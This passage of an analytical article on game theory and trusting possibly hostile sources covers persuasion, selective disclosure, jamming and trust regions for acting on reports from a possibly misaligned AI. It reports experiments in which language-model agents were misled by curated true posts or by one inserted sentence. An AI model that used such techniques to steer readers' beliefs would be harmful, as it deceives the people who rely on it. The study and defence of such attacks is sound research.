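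A strong claim is harder to interpret when some sources are honest. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, allowed for honest sources and credulous agents, and found that a sceptical agent may respond to a stronger claim with a more moderate action. The source may still make the stronger claim because credulous agents respond to it more strongly.

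### Rules that the source can predict

Good's proof assumes that the probability of each message in each state is fixed, but a source that knows how the agent will respond can change those probabilities. The agent that always assumes 95% accuracy picks 0.95 after "1" and 0.05 after "0". A source that always wants a higher number will report "1" every time. It will be right half the time, and the agent's average loss will be 0.4525, compared with 0.25 for not asking. A hostile source would always report the wrong state, for a loss of 0.9025. If the agent learned to reverse such reports, the hostile source could switch to jamming, mixing false reports with honest ones so that the agent learns nothing from the messages.

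The forum post *Bets and updating* describes an agent that is offered a bet on an election at attractive odds. The offer comes from one of two near-perfect predictors: Omega, which mainly wants the agent's money, or Omicron, which mainly wants the agent to believe something false about the election. If the agent's policy is to accept such bets, Omega will offer it losing ones. If its policy is to treat the offer as evidence and revise its beliefs, Omicron will make offers that mislead it. The agent should therefore neither accept the bet nor revise its beliefs, even though this means turning down a bet that looks good. One commenter replied that sufficiently good predictors would never approach an agent with this policy. Another pointed out that bookmakers face a real version of the problem. They accept only small bets from well-informed customers and then adjust their odds, which limits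 their losses while they learn.

Checking a source may mean relying on a second source that could also be dishonest. *Paranoia*, another forum post, describes dishonest car salesmen, dishonest car inspectors and dishonest agencies that rate the inspectors, and concludes that nobody has a general solution.

A stricter response is to make lying unprofitable. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* raises the question of how an agent should tell a real opportunity from a scam. In a reply on the same forum, one writer considered the principle that an ideal agent never rewards others for lying to it. Nobody would gain by lying if every agent followed this principle, but the writer rejected it because being impossible to exploit can leave an agent worse off than being exploited now and then. The writer compared the principle to executing everyone so that a murderer can't gain by refusing to confess.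 A commenter objected that companies sensibly pay security testers to deceive their staff, though the principle's proposer didn't count this as lying because the company has agreed to it.

In the market, the principle is too strict if half of the sellers with bad products lie whatever the buyer's agent does. Refusing to buy then denies the liars their profit but costs the buyer 40 cents per seller. If sellers lie only when it is profitable, always believing them costs the buyer 80 cents per seller, and refusing to buy is better.

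A rule that accounts for the sellers' incentives can beat both. Suppose a seller who admits that a product is bad can still sell it at a low price, for a profit of $3, and that the buyer breaks even on such a purchase. The buyer's agent commits to buying only half the time when a seller says "high". A successful lie earns $6, so lying now earns an average of $3, no more than telling the truth. If sellers then tell the truth, the buyer gains an average of 80 cents per seller (0.4 × ½ × $4), but misses half of the good products. The agent also has to keep to the rule, because once sellers are honest it would gain more by buying every time, and sellers who expected that would lie again.

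### When others know that the agent can ask

Asking can harm an agent even if nobody lies. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender can learn the state from an AI whose only goal is to help the defender. The state is A or B, with equal probability. The defender guesses the state or declines to guess, while an attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. The table gives the defender's payoff first.

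| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender doesn't guess. The attacker expects this and chooses R, so the defender gets 3. With the AI, the defender learns the state privately and guesses correctly, which is better for it whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this too and switches to L, so the defender gets only 2.

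The defender would like the AI to stay silent, but a promise of silence is credible only if it is binding. If the attacker believed a non-binding promise and chose R, the AI could raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 by revealing the state.

A public answer can do far more damage. In another game from Mattsson and colleagues, the AI can prove to everyone whether the defender is strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which, it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An AI that wants to help the defender will always reveal strength, because that deters the attacker completely. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when it is strong and −10 when it is weak, an average of −3.5.

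Economists have known since at least Thomas Schelling's work in 1960 that information can have negative value in strategic settings. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) gave the best-known market version. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farms, and neither farmer knows which. Both gain by agreeing to share the surviving crop. If a forecast tells them which farm will flood before they agree, the farmer whose crop is safe has no reason to sign, so both lose their insurance. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

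Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. Information doesn't hurt the player who receives it in zero-sum games, provided the players share the same beliefs, or in games where everyone prefers the same outcome. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identified a class of games of this second kind in which more information benefits all the players, with Blackwell's single decision-maker as a special case.

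These effects give power to an informed outsider with no stake in the game's moves. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir call this outsider a "maven" and study which outcomes it could bring about just by choosing what to tell the players. An agent that asks a maven for help should therefore consider what the maven is telling everyone else.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of showing that information hurts, which compares the equilibria of two different games. If both situations are parts of one larger game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when only its own information improves. In the guessing game, a defender that learned the state while the attacker still thought it ignorant would get 4 instead of 3. The defender is harmed because the attacker knows that it can ask.

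### The price of an answer

Asking also takes money, computation and time, so an agent should ask only if it expects to gain more than it spends. In the squared-loss example, a source known to be 60% accurate lowers the average loss by 0.01, and one known to be 95% accurate lowers it by 0.2025. An agent that mistakes the first for the second would spend up to 0.2025 on an answer that raises its average loss by 0.1125.

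Charging for information can help the agent that would have to pay, if other players react to the price. In the guessing game, knowing the state is worth 1 to the defender whichever option the attacker chooses, so the defender wouldn't ask if the AI charged 1.10 per answer. An attacker that knew the price would then choose R, and the defender would get 3 instead of the 2 it gets when answers are free.

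## Misleading with true statements

A source can steer a decision without saying anything false. It can choose which facts to look for, which to show and how to arrange them. A rule against lying doesn't prevent this, and an agent that verifies every statement can still end up with the wrong belief.

### Choosing the test in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially believe the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

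With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants who test positive are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions, but convicting is still a best response to a positive result.

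Her verdict is right for the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, or 70% of the time. Acquitting everyone would also have been right 70% of the time. The evidence therefore doesn't improve her accuracy, but it raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from 0 to 60%. The judge could do better by committing in advance to a stricter standard, such as convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor would then need a test with far fewer false positives, and she would convict a third of defendants and be right about 97% of the time.

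In general, we can find the best test by plotting the source's payoff against the querying agent's posterior. Here the payoff is 0 for probabilities of guilt below 50% and 1 from there on. A test replaces the prior with one of several possible posteriors, which average out to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that for any set of posteriors with this average, there is a test that produces it. If a test leads to two posteriors, the source's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between their points on the graph. The best test maximizes this height. The greatest heights for all priors form the *concave envelope*, which has the shape of a string stretched tight over the graph. In the example, the string rises from 0 at a probability of 0 to 1 at a probability of 50%, so its height at the prior of 30% is 0.6. The source gains from running a test only at priors where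 the string lies above the graph.

The judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence, and when she convicts, the evidence has barely persuaded her. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both results hold quite generally when the source uses the test that is best for it. If an agent keeps finding the evidence only just strong enough, the source may be designing its tests this way.

A source can gain a lot from commitment. In the market described earlier, where 40% of products are good, cheap talk led to no sales. Suppose the seller could commit, before learning the quality, to a public test that passes every good product and two thirds of the bad ones. Half of the products that pass would be good, so the buyer's agent would be willing to buy them, and 80% of all products would sell. The seller would earn an average of $4 per product and the buyer nothing. The think tank that recommended its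 favourite reform too often would also gain from commitment. It got an average of 1 because the lawmaker followed that recommendation only half the time. If it could commit to the same rate of false recommendations, the lawmaker could safely follow every one, and the think tank would get 1.67.

Laws, contracts and public registers can provide such commitment. Medical journals, for example, require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a source gains at least as much with full commitment as in any other communication game with the same payoffs, including one in which it follows its rule only some of the time. The concave envelope therefore gives an upper limit on what a source can gain from persuasion.

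### Showing only the best results

Many sources make no commitments and show their best evidence. Suppose a vendor's agent claims that a tool is reliable and shows three favourable test results. Each test comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. If these were the only tests, the results would multiply the odds that the claim is true by (0.8/0.4)³ = 8, raising a probability of 50% to 89%.

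If the vendor ran ten tests and picked three favourable results to show, the querying agent learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. The probability of that is 0.9999 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false, so the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of only 1.2.

| Tests the vendor ran | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 89% |
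| 4 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20 | 1.004 | 50% |

If the agent doesn't know how many tests there were, it should average the probabilities of seeing three favourable results, not the multipliers. When three and ten tests are equally likely, the odds rise by a factor of (0.512 + 0.9999)/(0.064 + 0.833), or about 1.7. This is much closer to 1.2 than to 8 because a vendor with ten tests is far more likely to have three good results to show.

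An agent that takes the three results at face value can do worse than one that never asks. With the squared losses used earlier, it picks 0.89 whenever it sees three favourable results. Even if it made no error in any other case, its average loss would be about 0.33, compared with 0.25 for not asking. Choosing which tests to see would help, but checking that the results are genuine wouldn't, because they are. If the agent asks for tests 2, 5 and 9 and all three are favourable, they count for the full factor of 8.

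These calculations assume that the vendor could show only three results. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a sale with such a limit and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports its most favourable results. The buyer allows for this by assuming that the hidden results are no better than the worst one shown. If the vendor could freely have shown all ten results, and the agent knows this, showing only three means that the other seven were unfavourable. Each of those multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.6, or one third, so all ten together multiply them by 8/3⁷. The odds fall by a factor of about 273, which makes showing only three favourable results strong evidence against the claim.

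### Why silence can force full disclosure

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller can make vague statements, such as "at least six", but not false ones.

Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers take silence to mean an average box of 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 would then say so. The silent sellers' boxes would now average 25 apples, so sellers with more than 25 would speak up too. This continues until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak. Buyers therefore take silence to mean an empty box and "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Game theorists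 call this *unravelling*.

Milgrom proves the result more directly. A seller can always prove its exact quality, so in equilibrium buyers never underestimate it. By Bayes' rule, buyers' estimates must average to the true average quality. Since buyers never underestimate a seller, they can't overestimate one either, so they learn everything that matters to their decision.

Grossman's argument covers even a monopolist with no repeat customers, which has the most to gain from misleading buyers. But it requires the querying agent to know which direction the source wants to push its estimate, since otherwise the agent can't tell which assumption about silence is the worst. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure also requires the cost of disclosing to be low enough that no source would be better off staying silent and having others believe the worst about it.

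Evidence can also be too coarse to settle the question. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of a job applicant whose degree proves that the applicant is skilled, but not whether the skill is in finance or accounting. To learn which, the firm has to rely on cheap talk, and all applicants prefer the finance job. In the best equilibrium, half of the accountants claim to be financial analysts, and the firm hires only half of the applicants who make that claim.

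### Sources that may have nothing to show

Unravelling also requires the querying agent to know that the source has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their share price. If investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent, and investors may think there is no forecast to disclose.

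Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the source has proof of it with probability h. The source wants the querying agent's estimate to be as high as possible. Let s be the agent's estimate after silence. A source with proof shows it only if the quality is above s. Silent sources are therefore a mixture of those with no proof, whose average quality is ½, and those hiding a quality below s, whose average is s/2:

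s = [(1 − h) × ½ + hs × s/2] / [(1 − h) + hs]

The solution is s = √(1 − h) / (1 + √(1 − h)). If three quarters of sources have proof, s is one third. Sources with proof then stay silent if their quality is below one third, and they make up half of all silent sources. Even if 99% of sources have proof, those with a quality below 0.09 hide it. This hurts sources with no proof, because the agent estimates their quality to be lower than the average of ½.

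An agent that ignores this and treats silence as no news estimates quality at 0.50. When three quarters of sources have proof, the true average quality after silence is then only 0.35. The agent wastes information, but it is no worse off than if it hadn't asked, because it would have chosen 0.50 anyway. Taking hand-picked results at face value is more dangerous because it moves the agent away from its prior.

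News from elsewhere can reveal that a source was hiding something. In Jung and Kwon's (1988) *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, managers stay silent until investors learn bad news independently, and then disclose that things aren't as bad as feared. In the example, a source with a quality of 0.3 stays silent as long as silence leads others to estimate its quality at one third. If outside news lowers that estimate to 0.2, the source will produce its proof, which suggests that it had the proof all along. A competing source may also disclose what the first one left out.

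A querying agent can limit this kind of hiding by asking for proof that the source has no evidence, such as a complete log of the tests it ran. But the log must be hard to forge, or the source can delete the bad results.

### Language models misled by true information

A sceptical reader allows for how a source selected its evidence. Two experiments from 2026 found that language models often fail to do this.

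In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini picked facts from tweets about the event that were labelled true or non-rumour, and turned them into a short sequence of posts. It was not allowed to use tweets that stated the rumour or to present the rumour as established. Another instance of the same model checked the posts against the original tweets. The agents under test read the posts and reported their conclusions before seeing the rumour. They then judged whether the posts supported it.

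Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. On average, proprietary models accepted them 74.4% of the time and open-weight models 70.3%. In one case, the posts mentioned that a police officer was present when the attack began and later that he had died. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of the deaths. In another case, the agent mistook a count of 13 people for 13 hostages.

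Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the experiment measured how often agents accepted unsupported claims, not quite how often they were wrong. Most of the models were also small or old, and the newest dated from 2025. But the way the posts were put together clearly mattered. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure of drafting, ordering and revising, and 26.8% when one agent wrote the posts from a single prompt.

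Having more agents read the same posts helped little. Across groups of models, a majority vote of five readers still accepted 60–75% of the rumours. A separate judge model that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58–70%. The readers all saw the same selection of posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

Hu and colleagues also tested a warning that appeared when the posts promoted a claim but no single post established it. The warning and a new option to answer "uncertain" together raised the accuracy of four open-weight models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66%, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the warning, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the version with fictional names, and lower on the original. The monitor also found no post that established the claim in 61% of the feeds built around true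 claims, so an agent that always followed this check would reject many true claims.

The other experiment added a single sentence and left all the original evidence in place. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, gave 18 models medical abstracts to interpret and computer code to check for security flaws. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, generated the added sentences, which were based on the source material and cast doubt on whether the evidence led to the right answer. In one case, the addition was a correct note that a piece of code wrote to memory safely. The tested model then classified the whole program as safe with 98% confidence, although it had previously caught an unrelated flaw that was still there.

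When the attacker could try up to ten sentences, it overturned an average of 54.9% of the correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% of those from open-weight models. The second figure needs some caution because many of the open-weight models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Half of the code samples contained flaws, and these models classified only 54% of the samples correctly before the attack. Answers were also more likely to change by chance over ten attempts than over one.

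The results are more convincing for attacks in which the attacker chose a single sentence without seeing the model's response. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most accurate model on the medical questions, still changed 26.8% of its correct medical answers and 20.5% of its correct code answers. AI judges found invented facts in 3–12% of the sentences, depending on the task and on how the attacker chose the sentence, but that is too few to account for most of the changed answers.

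## How far to trust a source that may be hostile

When one side's gain is always the other's loss, messages that don't themselves affect either side's payoff are worthless. But a querying agent rarely knows that its source is opposed to it in this way. More often, the source is probably honest but may be hostile, for example because an attacker has taken it over. Let α be the probability that the source reports honestly. Otherwise it is hostile and sends whatever messages minimize the querying agent's payoff. The querying agent knows α but can't tell whether the source is honest or hostile.

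### Jamming

If a source knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, it is as useful when it always lies as when it never does, because the querying agent can reverse every answer. If α were 0.3 and the hostile source always lied, 30% of the answers would be right, and an agent that reversed them all would be right 70% of the time.

The hostile source does more damage by jamming, which requires it to tell the truth some of the time. If it lies with probability λ, the overall probability of a false answer is (1 − α)λ. Setting this to one half gives

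λ = 1 / (2(1 − α))

With α = 0.3, the hostile source should lie 71% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 30 are honest, 50 are hostile lies and 20 are true answers from the hostile source. Whatever the right answer is, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so neither answer changes the agent's prior belief. The agent gains nothing by following the answers or reversing them.

A probability can't exceed 1, so jamming works only if α is at most one half. When α is 0.8, at least 80% of the answers are right, even if the source always lies when it is hostile. In the earlier squared-loss example, the agent picked a number between 0 and 1 and lost 0.25 on average without asking. If it asks this source, it should pick 0.8 after "yes" and 0.2 after "no", for an average loss of at most 0.16. Treating the answers as certain could result in an average loss of 0.20.

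### The trust region

Most sources deal in degrees of belief, such as a 70% chance that a part will fail. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, a paper first circulated in February 2026, work out the best response to such reports. In their model, an honest source has partial information about the state and reports its posterior. A hostile source has the same information but can report any belief it likes. The querying agent may have information of its own, and it knows how often an honest source would hold each belief. It chooses a rule for acting on reports that maximizes

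α × (average payoff with an honest source) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that a hostile source could cause)

Dworczak and Smolin use the second term as a precaution because the agent can't rule out any behaviour by a misaligned AI, whether or not the AI is trying to do harm. A source that is only biased or faulty can't leave the agent with less than this guarantee.

They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a *trust region*, a connected set of beliefs that the querying agent takes at face value. If a report falls outside it, the agent acts as if the source had reported the closest belief on the region's boundary. The agent then combines that belief with its own information by Bayes' rule. With two states, the region is an interval that contains the prior. If the interval runs from 33% to 67%, the agent treats a report of 60% as 60% and a report of 99% as 67%.

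A wider region lets the agent use more of what an honest source knows, but it also lets a hostile source push the agent further from the truth. The best region balances the two effects.

With three or more states, the boundary has many points, so "closest" needs a definition. Dworczak and Smolin use the *Bregman distance* from belief A to belief B, which is the expected payoff the agent loses by acting on B when A is correct. If the same action is best under both beliefs, the distance is zero, even if their probabilities are very different. With squared losses and two states, the distance is the square of the difference between the two probabilities. The agent replaces an untrusted report with the trusted belief that would lose it the least expected payoff if the report were honest. A hostile source steers the agent to the trusted belief furthest from what the source knows.

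An agent that uses a trust region doesn't have to commit to acting against its own interest, as the buyer's agent did when it promised to buy only half the time. In equilibrium, a hostile source sends only reports outside the region, so reports inside it come from honest sources and the agent is right to believe them under Bayes' rule. The hostile source spreads its false reports over the extreme values, sending each just often enough that the correct posterior is the belief on the boundary. An agent that moves an extreme report to the boundary is therefore updating correctly, and it could do no better even if it knew the hostile source's whole strategy. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such an equilibrium exists when the possible beliefs and the agent's possible private information are finite, and they construct one for two states with a continuous range of beliefs.

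### How wide the region should be

Suppose two states are equally likely and an honest source's belief is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent has no information of its own, and its loss is quadratic. By symmetry, the trust region runs from ½ − r to ½ + r. A hostile source reports a high number when its belief is below one half and a low number when its belief is above one half.

A report above the region therefore comes either from an honest source with a belief above ½ + r or from a hostile source with a belief below one half. The upper end of the region has to equal the average belief in this mixture. Dworczak and Smolin's solution, for α above one half, is

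r = r₀(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / α

where r₀ is the furthest that an honest belief can be from the prior, here ½.

With α = 0.8, r is 0.174 and the region runs from about 0.33 to 0.67. We can check the upper end with 1,000 sources, of which 800 are honest. Of the honest sources, 261 hold beliefs above 0.674, with an average of 0.837. Another 100 sources are hostile and hold beliefs below one half, with an average of 0.25. The average over all 361 is 0.674, which matches the upper end.

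The table gives the region for several values of α, along with the average loss if the hostile source does as much damage as it can. The average loss is 0.25 without asking and 0.1667 after asking a source that is certain to be honest.

| α | Trust region | Loss with the trust region | Loss if the agent believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.2474 | 0.4000 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.2253 | 0.2833 |
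| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.2031 | 0.2250 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.1876 | 0.1958 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.1717 | 0.1725 |

If an agent believes every report, asking is sure to beat not asking only when α is above 6/7, or about 86%. If it uses a trust region, any α above one half is enough, though the gain at 0.6 is tiny.

Even when α is 0.99, the agent should read a report of certainty as about 92%. The discount is much larger than the 1% risk of hostility because honest sources seldom hold such extreme beliefs, while hostile ones always report them. Out of 10,000 sources, 813 honest ones have beliefs above 0.92, and 50 hostile ones falsely report such beliefs. About one in 17 of these reports therefore comes from a hostile source, which sends it when the evidence points the other way.

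The 92% figure assumes that honest beliefs are spread evenly. If an honest source always knew the answer, it would report certainty every time, and the agent should then read "certain" as 99%.

Dworczak and Smolin apply the same formula to a doctor who decides whether a patient needs further tests. She examines the patient herself, and an AI reports the probability of illness from an X-ray. In the symmetric version, the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If α is 0.8 and the AI reports 99%, she reads it as 67% and orders the tests unless her own evidence puts the probability of illness below 33%. If she trusted the AI completely, she would order them unless her own evidence put it below 1%. The AI's report alone can therefore never determine her decision. If catching a sick patient matters more than sparing a healthy one unnecessary tests, the region shifts upwards, so she trusts high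 reports more and low reports less. At high probabilities she would usually order the tests anyway, so a false report there changes fewer of her decisions.

People in experiments also tend to avoid extreme beliefs, even when the evidence supports them. Dworczak and Smolin note that this would be a sensible precaution against a source that might be hostile, though psychologists usually count it as an error.

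### How much honesty makes asking worthwhile

Asking always helps if α is above one half and any change in the querying agent's beliefs would change what it should do. With only two states, asking helps only if α is above one half, because a hostile source can otherwise jam the messages. With N states, the required α can be as low as 1/N.

Suppose a spare part is in warehouse A, B or C, with equal probability, and the source knows which. To jam the messages, a hostile source has to keep the probability of each answer the same wherever the part is. Let α, the probability that the source is honest, be 0.4. When the part is in A, the answer "A" then has a probability of at least 40%, because an honest source would give it. The hostile source would have to make "A" at least 40% likely when the part is in B or C as well, and do the same for the other two answers. The three probabilities would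 then add up to at least 120%, which is impossible. Jamming works only if α is at most 1/3.

An agent that follows this source finds the part at least 40% of the time, compared with 33% for a guess, even though the source is more likely to be hostile than honest. With ten warehouses, following the source would beat guessing for any α above 10%. To jam the messages, a hostile source has to send each of the many wrong answers often enough to hide the right one.

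The threshold depends on how many independent ways the honest source's belief can vary, so a large number of states doesn't guarantee a low threshold. If the source can only report one of two beliefs, the threshold is one half however many states there are. It is also one half if honest beliefs are spread symmetrically around the prior in every direction, because a hostile source can then report the mirror image of what it believes.

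### All or nothing when there are two actions

The querying agent also needs enough actions to make use of the information. If it has only two actions and no information of its own, α has to be at least one half, no matter how many states there are. The best rule is then almost always to believe either every report or none.

Let G be the average gain from taking the riskier action exactly when it is the better one, and L the average loss from taking it exactly when it is the worse one. Dworczak and Smolin show that the agent should follow the source if α is above

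max(L, G) / (L + G)

and ignore it if α is below.

In the earlier market, 40% of products were good, and the buyer gained $4 by buying a good product and lost $4 by buying a bad one. Suppose an inspection agent knows each product's quality but may be hostile. If the buyer's agent follows an honest inspector, it gains an average of $1.60 per product (0.4 × $4). If it follows a hostile one, it buys only the bad products and loses an average of $2.40 (0.6 × $4). The threshold for α is therefore 2.40/(1.60 + 2.40), or 60%. With α at 80%, following the inspector is worth at least 80 cents per product. With α at 55%, the buyer's agent should buy nothing. Following the advice half the time would be no better than buying nothing, because it would halve both the gains and the losses.

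The threshold rises with the stakes. If a bad product cost the buyer $40 instead of $4, L would be $24 and the inspector would have to be honest at least 94% of the time.

The doctor also had only two actions, but her response to the AI was gradual because she had her own evidence. A small change in how she read the report changed her decision for only some patients.

### Limiting what a hostile source can influence

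An agent that makes many decisions of the same kind can also limit how many of them a source can affect. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a hospital deciding which patients should get a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 otherwise. The hospital knows that 40% of patients would benefit, but not which ones. It gives an AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

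At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the AI says so, and the hospital gets 0.4 per patient. At worst, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that none of them would benefit and that two thirds of the larger group would. The hospital then treats the larger group and loses 0.6 per patient. Checking the AI's report against hospital records wouldn't reveal the lie, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, the correct overall rate.

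The hospital can protect itself by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If the smaller group is just under 20% of the total, the AI can't make a case for treating everyone else, because more than half of them would have to benefit, and that would put the overall rate above the known 40%. The best outcome is now a gain of about 0.2 per patient, and the worst is a loss of about 0.2.

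If the hospital gives the best case a weight of α and the worst case 1 − α, it should use the 40% group when α is above two thirds, use the smaller group when α is between one half and two thirds, and tell the AI nothing when α is below one half. The weights also account for luck in the data, because the best case assumes that the attribute happens to identify the right patients perfectly.

In their June 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) give the hospital two controls. The hospital fixes the share of patients that the AI may select for treatment, and it limits how much the AI's inputs can reveal. In one example, 4/9 of patients would benefit and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI has unrestricted inputs and selects 4/9 of the patients, the weighted payoff is −1/9, so the hospital would do better without the AI.

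Now suppose the AI may select only one patient in six. Its inputs let it identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not any group with less than a one-third chance of benefiting. An aligned AI selects only patients who benefit, for a gain of 1/6. A hostile one selects patients with a one-third chance, for a loss of 1/18. The weighted payoff is now +1/36, although the hospital thinks the AI is more likely to be hostile than aligned. An aligned AI gains three times what a hostile one loses, so the weighted payoff is positive whenever α is above one quarter. The cap on treatments is essential because without it, a hostile AI could recommend treatment for everyone who was unlikely to benefit.

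Treatment caps are not enough if inputs are unrestricted. Every increase in the best-case payoff then lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount, so the hospital again needs an α of at least one half.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that the hospital should rely on the AI first for patients whose chance of benefiting is closest to 50%. In their example, with the best limits for each group, their model implies that relying on the AI becomes worthwhile once α exceeds about 10% for patients aged 18–39, whose chance of benefiting is 4/9. The threshold is about 29% for those aged 40–75, whose chance is 7/10, and about 44% for the oldest group, whose chance is 1/10. When the odds are nearly even, the hospital can choose inputs that leave a hostile AI no patient who is much worse than average. But the closer α is to a group's threshold, the tighter the limits have to be and the less the hospital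 can gain.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that handing every decision to an AI requires its values to match the user's almost perfectly. Handing over particular kinds of problem can make sense even when the values match only moderately, if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough that the user can't.

### Committing to a rule part of the time

These results rely on some chance that the source is honest. In *Adversarial Elicitation* (February 2026), Iakovlev studies what a querying agent can guarantee itself when the source is biased rather than hostile and always wants the highest possible action. The game has several equilibria, and the agent may end up in the worst one. Without commitment, the worst equilibrium is babbling, where the source's messages carry no information. Fully committing to a rule doesn't help, because the source can still send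 noise and the agent then has to act on it.

Iakovlev's solution is for the agent to commit only partly. With probability χ, it must follow a rule announced in advance. Otherwise, it can take whatever action looks best after it receives the message.

In the two-state example, the state is low or high, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the source's payoff equals the action. The agent is bound half the time, and then it must choose 0 after "low" and 1 after "high". When it is free, it chooses 0 if it is sure that the state is low, 1 if it is sure that the state is high, and something in between if it is unsure. Like the think tank, the source will use both messages only if they are worth the same to it:

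½ × 0 + ½ × (free action after "low") = ½ × 1 + ½ × (free action after "high")

The free action after "low" must therefore be exactly 1 higher than the free action after "high". This is possible only if the two actions are 1 and 0, which means that the source reveals the state exactly but in reverse, with "low" convincing the agent that the state is high and "high" convincing it that the state is low.

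The agent loses a lot by getting information this way, because it takes exactly the wrong action whenever it is bound. With squared losses, its average loss is 0.5, which is twice the loss from not asking if the states are equally likely. If the agent commits more often, the two bound actions can be closer together. When it is bound 90% of the time, they can be 0.44 and 0.56, and the average loss falls to 0.28. But with these payoffs, the average loss never falls below 0.25.

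Partial commitment can help the agent if the source dislikes risk. Suppose the source's payoff is the square root of the agent's action. The agent is almost always committed to choosing 0.42 after one message and, after the other, to a gamble with a 79% chance of 0.67 and a 21% chance of 0. The source values the two equally, although the gamble has the higher average. Small adjustments to these actions, together with the slight chance that the agent is free, ensure that a source using both messages sends the one for the gamble when the state is high. The agent's average loss is then about 0.235.

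Iakovlev proves that, with two states and a mild extra condition, the agent can guarantee itself as much as it could get from the best rule with a cooperative source. With more states, the guarantee is usually lower. In an example with three types of insurance applicant, the insurer's payoff is 0.21 without communication, 0.23 with the best guarantee, and 0.27 with full commitment and a cooperative applicant. The agent gets the best guarantee by asking a single yes-or-no question, because allowing more possible answers gives the source more ways to be unhelpful.

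The guarantee excludes pure babbling, because Iakovlev assumes that the source doesn't send the same message in every state. This is a large exception, because babbling can get the source more than honesty does. In the two-state example, a source that always said "high" would get 1 when the agent was bound and 0.5 when it was free, for an average of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for revealing the state. Iakovlev cites evidence that people in experiments avoid sending the same message every time, but a software agent that maximizes its payoff may not avoid it.

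### What the querying agent has to know

All of these rules take α as given, but an agent will often have only a rough estimate of it. For a single question, the agent can average the values it thinks possible, as it would with a source's accuracy. If it can't assign probabilities to those values, it can use the lowest plausible one. An honest source is never worse for the agent than the most damaging hostile one, so if the true α is higher, the agent will do at least as well as the guarantee.

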